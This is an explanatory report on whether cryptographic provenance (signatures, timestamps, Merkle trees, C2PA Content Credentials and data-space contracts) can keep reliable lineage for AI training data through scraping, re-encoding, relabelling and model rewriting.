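# Cryptographic provenance for AI training data: can signed lineage survive scraping, copying and synthetic rewriting?

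## What signatures, timestamps and provenance records can prove

Cryptographic provenance attaches mathematical evidence to data so that someone who receives it later can check where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. Hashes and digital signatures already protect web connections and PDF contracts, and camera makers and the operators of image generators use them to label pictures. Several research groups have proposed using them for AI training data as well. Whether they are suitable for this depends on what happens to the data before it reaches a model.

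### How a training corpus comes together

AI models learn from a corpus, a very large collection of text, pictures or other files. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, saves whatever it finds. The developer then runs software that extracts the readable text from each page, discards menus and advertisements, and removes duplicates and pages that score badly on a quality filter. The software also mixes in books and program code, and splits the result into tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, write that such corpora contain trillions of tokens and that most are thinly documented. Common Crawl, the web archive behind much of the public training data, does not filter for copyright status, personal information or quality. The Pile, an 825-gibibyte English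 corpus from the research group EleutherAI, combined licensed sources with Books3, a set of books from a pirate library.

These cases lack lineage, the record of where a piece of data came from and every step it went through before training. (Some writers use "lineage" only for the processing steps and "provenance" for source and rights. Here lineage covers both.) Its absence has become expensive. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US judge held in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but downloading millions of pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and had to certify that it had trained no deployed model on the pirated sets. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that a developer now needs to show, source by source, how it obtained its data and on what terms. A spreadsheet that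 the developer wrote and could have changed later is weak evidence of that. Cryptographic records are stronger evidence, but they prove less than people often suppose.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short value that a public formula computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 formula returns 32 bytes whatever the size of the input. For the word "hello", the result begins 2cf24dba. For "Hello", which differs by a single bit in the usual encoding, it begins 185f8db3, so similar inputs don't produce similar hashes. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if a file's hash matches the one on record, it is, for all practical purposes, the same file that was originally hashed. But a hash alone doesn't show who recorded it, and anyone who can replace the file can usually replace a hash stored next to it.

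A digital signature ties the hash to a key. The signer has two linked numbers, a secret private key and a public key that anyone may have. Software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check the signature against it. The check succeeds only if the signature came from the matching private key and the file's bytes are unchanged.

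A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key approved exactly these bytes. It does not prove that the content is true, or that the signer made it, had any right to it, or was the first to sign it. The signer may have copied an article from a rival or made up the measurements in a table. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the standard for signed records called Content Credentials. *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) disclaims any judgement on whether provenance data is true, and explains that a successful check means the record is well formed, free from tampering, and signed by someone associated with a known trust list.

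In *Revealing the Landscape of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in the Context of Data Markets*, Munilla Garrido, Sedlmeir and colleagues (2022) class signatures and certificates as authenticity-enhancing technologies, which help a buyer assess whether data is authentic and intact. They also warn that a different technique, which lets several parties compute on secret inputs, cannot stop a participant from supplying false ones. Signatures cannot prevent false inputs either. If someone holds a lighter under a certified thermometer, the signature on the reading will still be valid even though the reading is wrong.

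The signer may have no view about the content. Under the C2PA standard, the signature comes from the vendor of the hardware or software that produced the record, as the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains. The group therefore wrote a separate, optional statement that lets a named photographer or author prove control of a digital identity and declare a role in the work. Without that statement, a valid signature on a photograph may identify only the maker of an editing program.

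### Certificates, revocation and time

A public key is a number, so the recipient needs a reason to connect it with a name. A certificate authority, which is a company or public body that checks applicants, provides one by signing a statement, called a certificate, that the key belongs to a particular holder for a set period. The authority's own key may be certified by another key, and so on, until the chain reaches a key on a list that the recipient's software already trusts. Browsers keep such a list for websites, and C2PA keeps one for Content Credentials. A certificate proves that the authority, following its own procedures, connected the key with the name, but dishonest people can also obtain certificates in their real names.

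The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations* (2025), written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares signatures, timestamps and provenance records to the work of a notary, who confirms a visitor's identity, witnesses the signature and keeps a register. It adds that organisations are unlikely to gain trust by signing their own records without a third party. The comparison works well for identity and date. The guidance also has the notary declare the document genuine, but an automated signing service does not establish that, because it signs whatever data it receives.

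When a signing key is stolen, the certificate authority revokes its certificate, announcing that nobody should rely on it any longer, and a recipient's software can query the authority for the current status. Revocation creates a problem for data signed before the theft, because the owner's earlier signatures and the thief's later ones are mathematically alike, and the thief can type any date into the file.

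A trusted timestamp can show that a signature was made before its key was stolen. In the standard protocol, RFC 3161, the signer sends a hash of the file to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time from its own clock, signs the two together and sends the result back. The authority never needs to see the file. If a thief takes a key on 1 June and the key is then revoked, a signature timestamped 3 March remains valid, because the thief could not have obtained a March timestamp after the theft. Without a timestamp, even a genuine signature can no longer be trusted. C2PA notes that a record without a timestamp also becomes invalid when its signing certificate expires, but the C2PA standard lets the holder add one at any time before then.

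A timestamp shows that data existed by a given moment, but not when it was created or who had it first. Someone who copies a poem can timestamp the copy even if the poet never timestamped the original. Timestamps are still useful for training data because they can rule out a model as the source of a text. A document with a sound timestamp from 2019 cannot be the output of a model built in 2025, and few other methods can establish this so firmly.

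According to the coalition's technical specification, C2PA signatures with trusted timestamps remain checkable indefinitely. That is true only while the underlying algorithms remain secure. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat to it. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that a British official called the discovery new and valid but declined to name the algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, add that the NSA, in its guidance, tells operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several methods, including some that software makers widely use for signing, but does not say that anyone has broken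 them. A US executive order sets 2031 as the deadline for moving digital signatures in high-value systems to methods that should resist quantum computers. Once a signature algorithm is broken, a forger can produce signatures that appear old. An archive's genuine old signatures then remain reliable evidence only if someone added a new timestamp, using a stronger algorithm, before the break.

### One signature for a billion documents

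A Merkle tree lets a developer sign a whole corpus with one signature that shows which documents belong together, which separate signatures on each document would not show. For four documents, d1 to d4, the developer uses a hash function H to compute H(d1), H(d2), H(d3) and H(d4), which are the leaves of the tree. The developer then joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair to get two values, h12 and h34. Joining and hashing those gives a single value, the root, which the developer signs.

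To prove that d3 belongs to the set, the developer hands over d3 and two hashes, H(d4) and h12. The recipient hashes d3, then hashes the result together with H(d4) to get h34. The recipient then hashes h12 and h34 together and compares the result with the signed root. If d3 differs by even a comma, the result will not match. The recipient does not need to see the other three documents.

Each doubling of the collection adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which uses such trees to put a value on training data, gives the general rule: for n documents the proof needs log₂ n neighbouring hashes. Thirty doublings of a single document give 1,073,741,824, so a billion documents need about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each that comes to 960 bytes, under a kilobyte, to tie one document to a collection that may fill a data centre. (The leaves alone would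 take up 32 gigabytes, but only the developer has to store them.)

The developer chooses what goes into each leaf of the tree. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a design for protecting audio training data, each leaf covers an identifier, the label and the hashes of the files, so changing any label changes the root and invalidates the signature. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also includes the source, the licence and a digest of the preprocessing. The signed root then fixes each item and what the developer declared about it, including any errors in the declaration at the time of signing.

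Proving that a document is absent from the set is harder, because a plain Merkle tree gives no short proof of absence. If the developer sorts the leaves by value, it can show the two adjacent leaves between which the missing one would fall, but this rules out only an exact copy of the document.

### Hard and soft binding

The proof holds only for those exact bytes, so it fails if someone opens one of the billion photographs and saves it again at a lower JPEG quality. JPEG describes a picture as a long series of numbers for its coarse and fine patterns of light and dark. It divides each number by a step size and rounds the result, and lower quality means bigger steps. With a step of 5, the number 47 is stored as 9, which decodes to 45. On the second save, with a step of 12, that 45 is stored as 4, which decodes to 48. The picture looks the same, but the file now holds a 4 where it held a 9,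 and similar changes run all through it. Its hash is completely different, so combining it with the 30 neighbouring hashes gives a different root. The proof would fail in the same way for a doctored photograph or a picture of something else, because a hash mismatch doesn't show how far apart two files are.

Signatures on text break just as easily. A publisher who signs a web page signs its code, but the extraction software in an ordinary training pipeline keeps only the paragraphs. The data therefore stops matching the signature at the first processing step, even if nobody has maliciously altered it. Whoever runs the extraction can sign a new record that links the old hash to the new one, but the recipient must then trust that party too.

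A hard binding is a strict link that uses a hash to tie a provenance record to a file. C2PA's term for a single signed record is a manifest, and every manifest must contain a hard binding. A soft binding is a looser link meant to survive re-encoding, and it comes in two forms.

The looser link can be a fingerprint, a value computed from features of the content that near copies share. One common method shrinks a picture to nine pixels by eight in shades of grey and records whether each pixel is brighter than the one to its right, which gives 64 yes-or-no answers. The photograph saved at lower quality will give the same 64 answers or differ in a few, and software might accept up to ten differences as a match. At the scale of a training corpus, this tolerance produces false matches. If the answers were coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would agree that closely about once in a hundred million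 pairs, so a search against a billion stored fingerprints would return around ten false matches. Real pictures have more in common than coin tosses do, which raises that number, though longer fingerprints reduce it. C2PA recommends that a person review any record found by fingerprint, which is sensible for a newsroom but not feasible for a crawl.

A watermark, by contrast, is a hidden signal that software places in the content itself, by slightly changing pixel values or, in text, by favouring some words over others in a pattern that a detector can test for. In C2PA's scheme, the signal carries an identifier that the recipient uses to look up the signed record in a repository. Someone must have inserted the watermark before the copy was distributed. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security does not count watermarking as a provenance mechanism, and it considers covert watermarks limited in effectiveness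 because few parties can detect changes to them. Even a successful lookup proves less than a hard binding, because the record describes the original file and the recipient has no proof of what has happened to this copy since.

### Five kinds of laundering

Laundering here means any step that leaves data usable for training but with a missing, replaced or false record of its origin. Much of it involves no intent to deceive. Five kinds matter because each defeats a different check.

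According to C2PA, platforms that do not support Content Credentials routinely remove or corrupt them during distribution. Without other identifying marks, a file whose credentials have been removed looks the same as one that never had any. A watermark or fingerprint may still link the file to a copy of its provenance record, if someone stored one.

Re-encoding changes the bytes, as with the photograph above. Sometimes the old record stays with the new file, and the check reports a mismatch. More often the record is lost too. Darapaneni and colleagues list screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths among the things that remove credentials.

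Re-signing with false claims is the attack that passes every test. Someone takes a file whose provenance record is gone, attaches a new one that gives a false origin, and signs it with a valid key. The standard allows this because honest users also need to add new credentials after a gap in a file's history. C2PA explains that recipients can then trust the file on the strength of the new signer. The signature proves who made the claim, but recipients must judge for themselves whether to trust that signer. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a white paper critical of the specifications, advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Training data is a less demanding use in that a single false record does little harm in a corpus of billions, but a more demanding one in that no editor will look at the record and notice something odd.

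Relabelling changes the information a dataset lists beside its content, but not the content itself. For example, someone might change a licence that forbids commercial use to one that allows it, or replace a forum's name with "web". A signature over the content alone still verifies after the change. To expose the change, the signature must also cover the label, as the leaves do in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, and the label must have been right when the developer signed it.

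Rewriting by a model obscures a text's origin more than other changes do. A language model can paraphrase an article so that the facts and their order stay the same but hardly a phrase does. The paraphrase won't match the original's hash, and a fingerprint based on wording has little to match. A watermark in the original's word choices may not survive when another system chooses new words. The operator can truthfully sign the result as the output of a certain model on a certain day without disclosing the source text. Summarising and reformatting were common on the web long before language models, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security observes that information there rarely persists in its original form. Models have made such rewriting inexpensive enough to apply to whole corpora.

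### Admitting signed data and excluding marked data

The damage from laundering depends on how a developer uses the records. One developer may admit only data with a valid record from an acceptable signer. Another may admit everything except data that carries a mark such as "made by AI" or "not for training". Both would run much the same software over the same records, but the first would reject data with no record and the second would admit it.

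In a hypothetical set of a million web pages, models wrote 200,000 and people wrote the other 800,000. Three quarters of the model-written pages carried a mark when they went online, but half of those marks have since been lost in copying. A developer who excludes marked pages catches 75,000 and takes in the other 125,000 model-written pages without knowing which they are. In general, if a share m of the unwanted pages starts out marked and a share r of the marks survives, a share 1 − mr of those pages gets through. Even if every model-written page started out marked (m = 1), losing half the marks (r = 0.5) would let 100,000 through.

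Now suppose that people signed 80,000 of their pages and half of those records have also been lost. A developer who admits only signed pages gets 40,000 instead of a possible 80,000. That is a real loss, but the developer has admitted no unsigned pages and can list every page in the dataset.

Incentives further favor admission filters over exclusion filters. Getting past an exclusion filter is easy because it only requires deleting a mark, which platforms already do routinely. Getting past an admission filter requires signing a false claim with a key that the developer accepts. The signature identifies the signer, so the developer can stop accepting that signer's key and remove every document admitted under it. Both filters are vulnerable to re-signing and to labels that were false from the start, but exclusion also fails when the mark is missing.

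Admitting only pages with valid provenance records makes a training corpus smaller and less balanced. Signing takes money and changes to working routines, so the admitted pages will come disproportionately from organisations that can manage both, such as press agencies and government departments, whose writing is a poor sample of how people write. A valid record also doesn't imply permission to train on a page. An author can sign a page in order to refuse that use, so the developer has to read the claims as well as check the signature. Version 2.0 of the C2PA specification, released in January 2024, dropped its statement on training and data mining, and slides from C2PA (2024) list the subject among those handed to the Creator Assertions Working Group. Software that reads only the core standard will therefore miss refusals recorded under the working group's standard.

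The effect of a stripped provenance record therefore depends largely on the default rule. If developers may use anything whose owner has not objected, a stripped record benefits the developer and harms the owner. If they may use only what an owner has licensed, the developer loses the use of any document whose record is stripped. The stricter rule is easiest to follow where suppliers have agreed in advance to sign everything they deliver, because the buyer can return an unsigned file and ask for an explanation, whereas on the open web there is usually no supplier to ask.

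## Signed data exchange between known partners in European data spaces

A data space is a network of organisations that share data under common rules and agree in advance what they will sign. Each member keeps its data on its own systems until it decides to share some. The aim is sovereign data exchange, sharing data with third parties while keeping control over who uses it and how. Two European initiatives have provided the model for data spaces. The International Data Spaces Association (IDSA) publishes rules and reference designs for International Data Spaces (IDS). Gaia-X, a federation for data and cloud services, had about 300 member organisations in January 2025, according to *Data Portability Revisited* (2026). The car industry's data space, Catena-X, follows the IDS design.

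### One exchange, step by step

IDSA illustrates its approach with a supplier and a manufacturer that exchange data to reduce risks in their supply chain. Suppose the supplier makes bearings and has 40,000 vibration recordings from its test benches, each labelled "sound" or "worn". The manufacturer, a carmaker, wants to use the recordings to train a model that detects failing bearings.

Both companies must first join the data space, whose governance authority (one body or several) sets the conditions. As Lohmöller, Pennekamp and colleagues explain in *On the need for strong sovereignty in data ecosystems* (2022), IDS requires applicants to have their software and security procedures certified, and confirms the result with a certificate for the applicant's key. Gaia-X asks for a self-description in a standard format and checks its claims before admission. Under the rules in IDSA's *Knowledge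 Base* (2026), only organisations can take part directly, and private individuals need a service that an organisation runs for them. Admission provides strong identification, because each key belongs to a vetted legal entity that a partner can sue.

When the carmaker's software contacts the supplier's, each presents verifiable credentials instead of relying on a central login service. A verifiable credential is an issuer's signed statement about the holder, such as "this company is a member" or "an auditor has certified its software". The recipient checks the issuer's signature, decides whether it accepts that issuer, and makes the holder prove control of the key named in the credential, so a thief cannot use a copied credential without the key.

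The two sides then agree a contract through their connectors, the programs that represent them in the data space. The supplier's connector offers the recordings with a usage policy written in a machine-readable language, usually ODRL. The policy might let the carmaker train one model before the end of 2027, forbid it to pass the recordings on, and require it to delete them afterwards. IDSA's *Specification* defines the messages for this negotiation, including a request, an offer, an agreement and a verification of the agreement. In ENVITED-X, a data space for automotive simulation, the association ASCS specifies that both parties sign the contract as a verifiable credential and that the provider enters the agreement in a shared registry. Neither company can then plausibly deny the terms. The automated contract usually refines an ordinary legal one, which sets the payment and the penalties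 for a breach.

*A Service Architecture for Dataspaces* (2025) divides a connector into a control plane that negotiates and a data plane that moves the files. The recordings travel directly from one company to the other. Encrypting the connection exposes any change made in transit, but it gives the carmaker no evidence to show a third party a year later. To provide lasting evidence of integrity, the supplier has to sign a hash, or the root of a Merkle tree, covering all 40,000 recordings and their labels, and the contract should refer to it. Munilla Garrido and colleagues found several data market designs in which the seller publishes the hash before the transfer so that the buyer can check the delivered data against it.

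Finally, the partners can log the exchange. Fraunhofer's *Clearing House* describes a service that records transactions, their participants and references to the legal contracts in a form that nobody can later repudiate, and that forwards billable use for settlement. The log provides accountability and, if the service dates its entries reliably, shows when the exchange took place. It does not show when the bearings were tested. A trusted timestamp on the Merkle root, obtained on the day of the test, would better indicate that date. Logging may also be voluntary, since IDSA says that connectors "may" log information in the clearing house. A partner who wants a complete record therefore has to require logging in the contract.

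The carmaker then has evidence for each source of its data, which scraped corpora lack. It can name the supplier, produce the terms, and show that the files in its training set are the ones it received. But if the supplier bought some of the recordings from a test laboratory, the evidence traces them only to the supplier, unless the laboratory also signed its delivery.

### What the recipient still has to take on trust

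Munilla Garrido and colleagues put authenticity-enhancing technologies in their own class because an earlier classification had grouped them with privacy technologies, though many of them don't protect privacy. Besides signatures, the class includes decentralised identifiers, which need no central registry, and distributed ledgers, which are databases copied across many computers so that no single operator can rewrite an entry. Some technologies belong to both the privacy and authenticity classes. For example, a zero-knowledge proof can convince a buyer that a statement about data is true without revealing the data.

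Their review notes that a recipient who has checked a signature still has to trust the sender that the data is authentic, which in the review's usage includes being truthful. If the bearing maker labelled worn bearings as sound before signing the data, every check in the exchange will still pass. A ledger does not help, because it preserves entries whether or not they are true.

One group of techniques in the class, truth discovery, does address content. It compares sources that ought to agree, such as neighbouring temperature sensors. It works only where the measurements are related, and recordings of different bearings are not. A simpler remedy is for the carmaker to require the supplier by contract to keep the bearings, and then to retest some of them. If 5 percent of the labels are false, a random sample of 100 has about a 99.4 percent chance of containing at least one false label (1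 minus 0.95 to the power of 100). The retest has little to do with cryptography, but the signature makes it worthwhile because the supplier cannot claim afterwards that it delivered different labels.

### Control over use, and the privacy cost of provenance

In 2022, researchers in Germany tried to establish what hinders sovereign data exchange and which technologies help. They searched three databases for work on data sovereignty, narrowed 205 hits to 14 publications, and added two more from the reference lists. They also interviewed six project managers and researchers, four of them by email. They derived 13 challenges from the publications and interviews, then mapped 16 technologies to them. Each researcher judged individually whether a technology helped with a challenge, and the group settled differences by discussion. The mapping therefore reflects expert opinion, and the team did not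 test whether practitioners could use it.

Control over usage and access came up most often, in seven of the publications and all six interviews. Provenance came up in seven of the 22 sources. The team credited seven technologies with helping to control usage and access and only five with helping to establish provenance, compared with eleven each for data quality and infrastructure security. No technology met every challenge. The sample is small, so these counts show little about how serious each problem is. The agreement among interviewees is also less surprising because the team had recruited people who had written about sovereign data exchange or worked on data sovereignty projects, where control over use is a central concern.

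The team also found that the challenges conflict with one another. To establish provenance, somebody has to log who sent which dataset to whom and what the recipient did with it. These facts are commercially sensitive even if the log contains none of the data. A competitor who saw in the log that a carmaker had suddenly bought 40,000 recordings of failing bearings would infer that the carmaker might have a reliability problem. More logging can therefore make companies less willing to share data. IDSA recognises this conflict in its current rulebook, which requires audit and notary services to balance provenance against privacy and to minimise the data they collect.

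Zero-knowledge proofs partly solve this problem. Munilla Garrido and colleagues suggest that a seller could prove that a certified sensor had signed the input to a calculation without disclosing either the sensor's identity or the reading. The proofs require a lot of computation, mostly by the seller. They also establish only what the parties chose to prove when they designed them, so an investigator who doesn't yet know what went wrong needs the log.

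### Promises, and hardware to enforce them

Access control determines, before the transfer, whether the carmaker may have the recordings. Usage control is supposed to govern what happens to them afterwards, and it is the weakest part of the design. Lohmöller and colleagues object that both IDS and Gaia-X rely on organisational measures, mainly certification before admission and contracts between members. After the transfer, the data's owner cannot monitor the recipient's systems or get credible proof that the recipient kept to the terms.

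They assume a "malicious but cautious" opponent, a member that will break any rule if it can do so without leaving evidence. At the carmaker, that might be a system administrator who copies the recordings to a machine that the connector doesn't monitor. The connector then deletes its own copy on the agreed date and correctly reports the deletion. The clearing house doesn't help either, because nothing forces a member to log each use. Members may have a reason to cheat, such as avoiding a fee for every use or using the data in a second project. An IDS connector can contain a security chip that confirms which software is running, but the chip doesn't encrypt the computer's memory, so an administrator can still read the data while the software is processing it.

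Contracts between firms work fairly well in other trades without technical enforcement, and a carmaker that depends on its suppliers has much to lose from a lawsuit. But somebody has to notice a breach before they can sue, and it is harder to notice that recordings have been used to train a model than that machine parts have been stolen.

The proposed remedy is a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running inside it. *Complementing Organizational Security in Data Ecosystems with Technical Guarantees* (Lohmöller, Matzutt and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype built from three such areas, called enclaves. The data owner encrypts the dataset, uploads it, and gives the key and the usage policy to a key enclave. When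 a buyer requests the data, the key enclave checks that the buyer is entitled to it, verifies the attestation of a policy enclave on the buyer's machine, and then sends the key to that policy enclave. The policy enclave checks the remaining terms, such as how often the buyer has already used the data, and starts a processing enclave with a program the data owner has approved. The processing enclave decrypts the data, runs the program and releases only the result. Because the buyer's administrator never sees the data, a term such as "delete after use" becomes enforceable.

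The team tested the prototype on genomic datasets of up to 6 megabytes. The whole exchange took about 50 times as long as it did without protection, mostly because of the time spent moving data in and out of the enclaves. The team expects newer processors to remove much of that delay. Even so, a text corpus such as the Pile is roughly 150,000 times as large as their largest test file.

Security may be a harder problem than speed. The data owner has to trust the chip manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly extracted data from such enclaves through side channels, such as the pattern in which a program reads memory. Someone must also review the approved program, because one that returns its input would release the entire dataset. Review is harder for AI training than for the gene analysis in the test. Training produces a model with millions or billions of numbers, from which an outsider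 can sometimes recover parts of the training data, so some of the recordings could leak even if the enclave releases only the model.

A watermark, by contrast, is meant to make a leak traceable after it has happened. Hellmeier (2026), in *Strengthening Data Sovereignty Through Digital Text Watermarking*, found existing technical means of keeping control over data limited and specialised. His method, Innamark, hides a message in a text by replacing ordinary spaces with lookalike space characters. It does not lengthen the text, and he tried it out in a data space. If a supplier marks each customer's copy differently, a leaked copy can reveal which customer it came from. The protection is weak for training data, because preparing text commonly includes converting every kind of space into the ordinary one, which erases the message.

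### Data spaces and AI training in 2025 and 2026

The Eclipse Foundation's *Dataspace Protocol* (2025), which defines how connectors publish data, negotiate agreements and arrange access, is now a stable release, but its use for AI training is less settled. *Policy-Driven AI in Dataspaces* (2025) describes IDS and Gaia-X as working implementations, but leaves to future research how AI models could apply IDS usage policies throughout their lifecycle. That would include what happens to a model when the licence for part of its training data expires. Removing that data's influence from the model is harder than deleting the files and may require retraining.

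*Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval* (2026) presents AI agents that find and process data in a data space for non-experts. The agents are tools for the data consumer rather than models that learn from the data, but the same negotiated terms apply to whatever they fetch.

In Japan, the Data Society Alliance is testing certificates that bind a dataset to its permitted uses, including the method and period of use and any redistribution. *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (Mano, Sugiyama and Hayashi, 2026) lists AI training among the actions that such terms need to permit or forbid explicitly. By that reasoning, a carmaker that licensed recordings only for quality control in 2022 may lack permission to train on them now, even if the signatures are valid.

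### The same conditions on the open web

Signed lineage works in a data space because the parties know each other, have a contract, face sanctions if they break it, and pass few copies between them, none of which is guaranteed when a crawler collects data from the web.

A simulation by Mano and colleagues suggests that knowing the parties matters more than inspecting the data. They modelled a market of 100 sellers and 200 buyers in which about 30 percent of sellers always sold fraudulent data and buyers noticed a fraud 30 percent of the time. When buyers relied only on their own experience, 29.7 percent of the data they bought was fraudulent, nearly the same as the share of fraudulent sellers. This fell to 0.1 percent with shared records of fraud, identity checks that kept excluded sellers from returning under new names, and an inspection that caught 90 percent of fraudulent data before the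 sale. Removing only the inspection raised the share to 1.4 percent, while removing only the identity checks raised it to 4.1 percent when every excluded seller returned under a new name.

They did not calibrate the model with real data, so the direction of these results is more informative than the figures. They also have an interest in the outcome, because Mano works for a data-trading company and Sugiyama for the alliance that promotes the certification body they studied. But the direction is still very likely right, because a blacklist is of little use against someone who can change names for the price of a web domain, and the usual website certificate proves only that its holder controls the domain. The web could not simply adopt the admission rules of a data space. Much of the web text that is useful for training comes from individuals writing on forums and blogs, often under pseudonyms,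 and IDSA's rules would admit them only through an organisation.

A data space connector withholds data until both sides have agreed to a contract, whereas a web server sends a page to whoever requests it, so its log shows a delivery but no agreement. Settling terms separately for a billion web pages would take almost 32 years at one second per negotiation, and most page authors would not reply. Signing at this scale is feasible, since one signature on a Merkle root can cover a billion documents. But the signer of a usage contract needs authority over every document in the set, and a forum's operator may not hold the rights to its users' posts. A developer that licenses a newspaper's archive recreates the conditions of a data space for that part of its corpus, because the publisher has a name and a legal address, generally knows which articles it may license, and can sign the files on delivery.

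Sanctions are weaker on the web, both against sites that supply false data and against developers who take data without permission. Lohmöller and colleagues assume that even a dishonest member of a data space behaves cautiously, because the others know who it is and a bad reputation would exclude it from future exchanges. A site that feeds false text to crawlers has no such reputation to protect. An author whose text was taken cannot have the developer expelled, and may never learn that the text was in the corpus. The author can only sue, which requires evidence of copying that the crawler's operator usually holds.

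A failed check is easier to resolve when there are few copies. If the carmaker's files don't match the signed root, the fault lies with the supplier, the carmaker or the connection between them, and the supplier can send the files again. A web article may appear on the publisher's site, in an aggregator's feed, in a forum post that quotes half of it, and on dozens of pages that copied it without credit. A crawler that finds an unsigned copy cannot determine how many times the article was copied or whom to ask for the original. Truth discovery fails for a related reason, because fifty pages that repeat one invented claim look like fifty independent sources.

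## Content Credentials on images, video and text copied from the web

When there is no supplier to ask about a file's origin, the evidence has to come with the file or be recoverable from its content. C2PA's Content Credentials are the best-known attempt to provide this evidence for images and video, and recent versions of the standard also cover plain text.

### Inside a manifest

When a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, the camera first writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the picture such as the camera's details and a thumbnail. One assertion, called the hard binding, holds a hash of the image data. The camera then lists the assertions and their hashes in a structure called the claim, and signs the claim with its private key. Because changing an assertion would change its hash,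 the signature protects all of them. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which the camera embeds in the JPEG file. If the camera is offline, C2PA guidance allows other software to add a trusted timestamp later.

The hash cannot cover the whole file, because the manifest is part of the file and writing the hash into it would change the bytes. The camera therefore declares an exclusion range, which is a range of bytes that the hash skips. Since version 2.2 (May 2025), the signer may also exclude the older metadata sections, where photographers put captions and copyright notices. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* calls the resulting guarantee "weak file integrity". The check detects any change to the picture data, but a file still passes if someone rewrites an excluded copyright notice.

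The photographer next brightens the picture in an editing program, which treats the camera's file as an ingredient. The program writes a second manifest that describes the edit, refers to the camera's manifest and contains a hash of the brightened picture. It then puts both manifests in the exported file. A recipient can compare the picture only with the hash in the newest manifest, called the active manifest, because the exported file no longer contains the original pixels. The recipient can still check the camera's signature, but has to trust the editing program's claim that the brightened picture came from the original.

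A validator program finds the active manifest, verifies its signature and traces the certificate to a trust list. It uses the timestamp to check whether the certificate was valid and unrevoked when the manifest was signed. It then recomputes the hashes of the assertions and the image, and checks the ingredients' manifests, a step that version 2.1 made compulsory. The validator cannot detect a false claim if a trusted device signed it.

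### From the camera to the dataset

Suppose the editing program also put an invisible watermark in the flood picture and stored a copy of the manifest online. The picture is 6,000 pixels wide and 4,000 high. The photographer posts it on a social network, which shows a copy 1,200 pixels wide. Someone posts a screenshot of that copy on a forum. A crawler finds the screenshot, and a dataset builder shrinks it to 512 pixels wide.

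If the network kept the uploaded file unchanged, the manifest would still be there and the hash would still match. Resizing recalculates the pixels, so even a manifest that stayed attached would fail the check. A careful service can record the resize as another edit by signing a new manifest for the smaller picture, with the larger one listed as its ingredient. Cloudflare, which delivers images for other companies' websites, offers an option to preserve credentials when it transforms a picture, and acknowledges that they would often have been lost before.

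The screenshot loses the manifest, even if the network preserved it, because the computer writes a new file from the pixels on the screen. The watermark and fingerprint may survive, since both depend on the picture's appearance. But if the screenshot includes the surrounding page, a fingerprint of the whole image will probably no longer match.

The crawler saves the forum's file unchanged, along with the forum's address, but neither leads back to the photographer. It might have received the signed original from the photographer's own website, depending on how that site serves its files. The Decoder found that right-clicking on a video from OpenAI's generator Sora and choosing "Save as" produced a file with no credentials, and a crawler requests files in much the same way.

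At 512 pixels wide, the picture has one pixel for about every 137 in the original. A fingerprint based on broad areas of light and dark will probably still match. Whether the watermark is still readable depends on its design. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) advises anyone who relies on such signals to test them against routine re-encoding and cropping. A dataset builder who wants to use credentials has to check them before shrinking the pictures and keep the results in a separate record.

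### What platforms and publishers keep

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight large social platforms using default settings. All eight removed the credentials (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). Only YouTube told viewers that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see. One clip cannot show how often each platform removes credentials, but the same result on all eight is unlikely to be an accident. Several of the companies involved, including Google and Meta, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

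Some platforms read the credentials before discarding them, and use them to label posts. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in 2025 and found that 169 received a correct label. In its second audit, of more than 200 posted items in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. These audits tested labels, which appear on the platform's page and are not included when the file is copied. To keep a label, a crawler would have to save it from the page along with the file.

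The audits also show that platforms differ in how they read provenance marks, even with a standard in place. IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, compared the March results with how each AI company marks its images. Instagram appeared to read an older IPTC metadata field but not C2PA manifests, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but it recognised OpenAI's manifests and missed Google's, which use a different version of the specification. A dataset builder's software would have to handle all these variants to avoid mistaking marked images for unmarked ones.

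Platforms removed metadata long before Content Credentials existed. When IPTC tested 15 social media sites in 2016, ten removed at least some metadata from downloaded images. The law may now do more than the standard to change this. From January 2027, California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to retain certain provenance data and signatures where technically feasible, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026). The act cannot help with screenshots or with copies that platforms stripped in earlier years.

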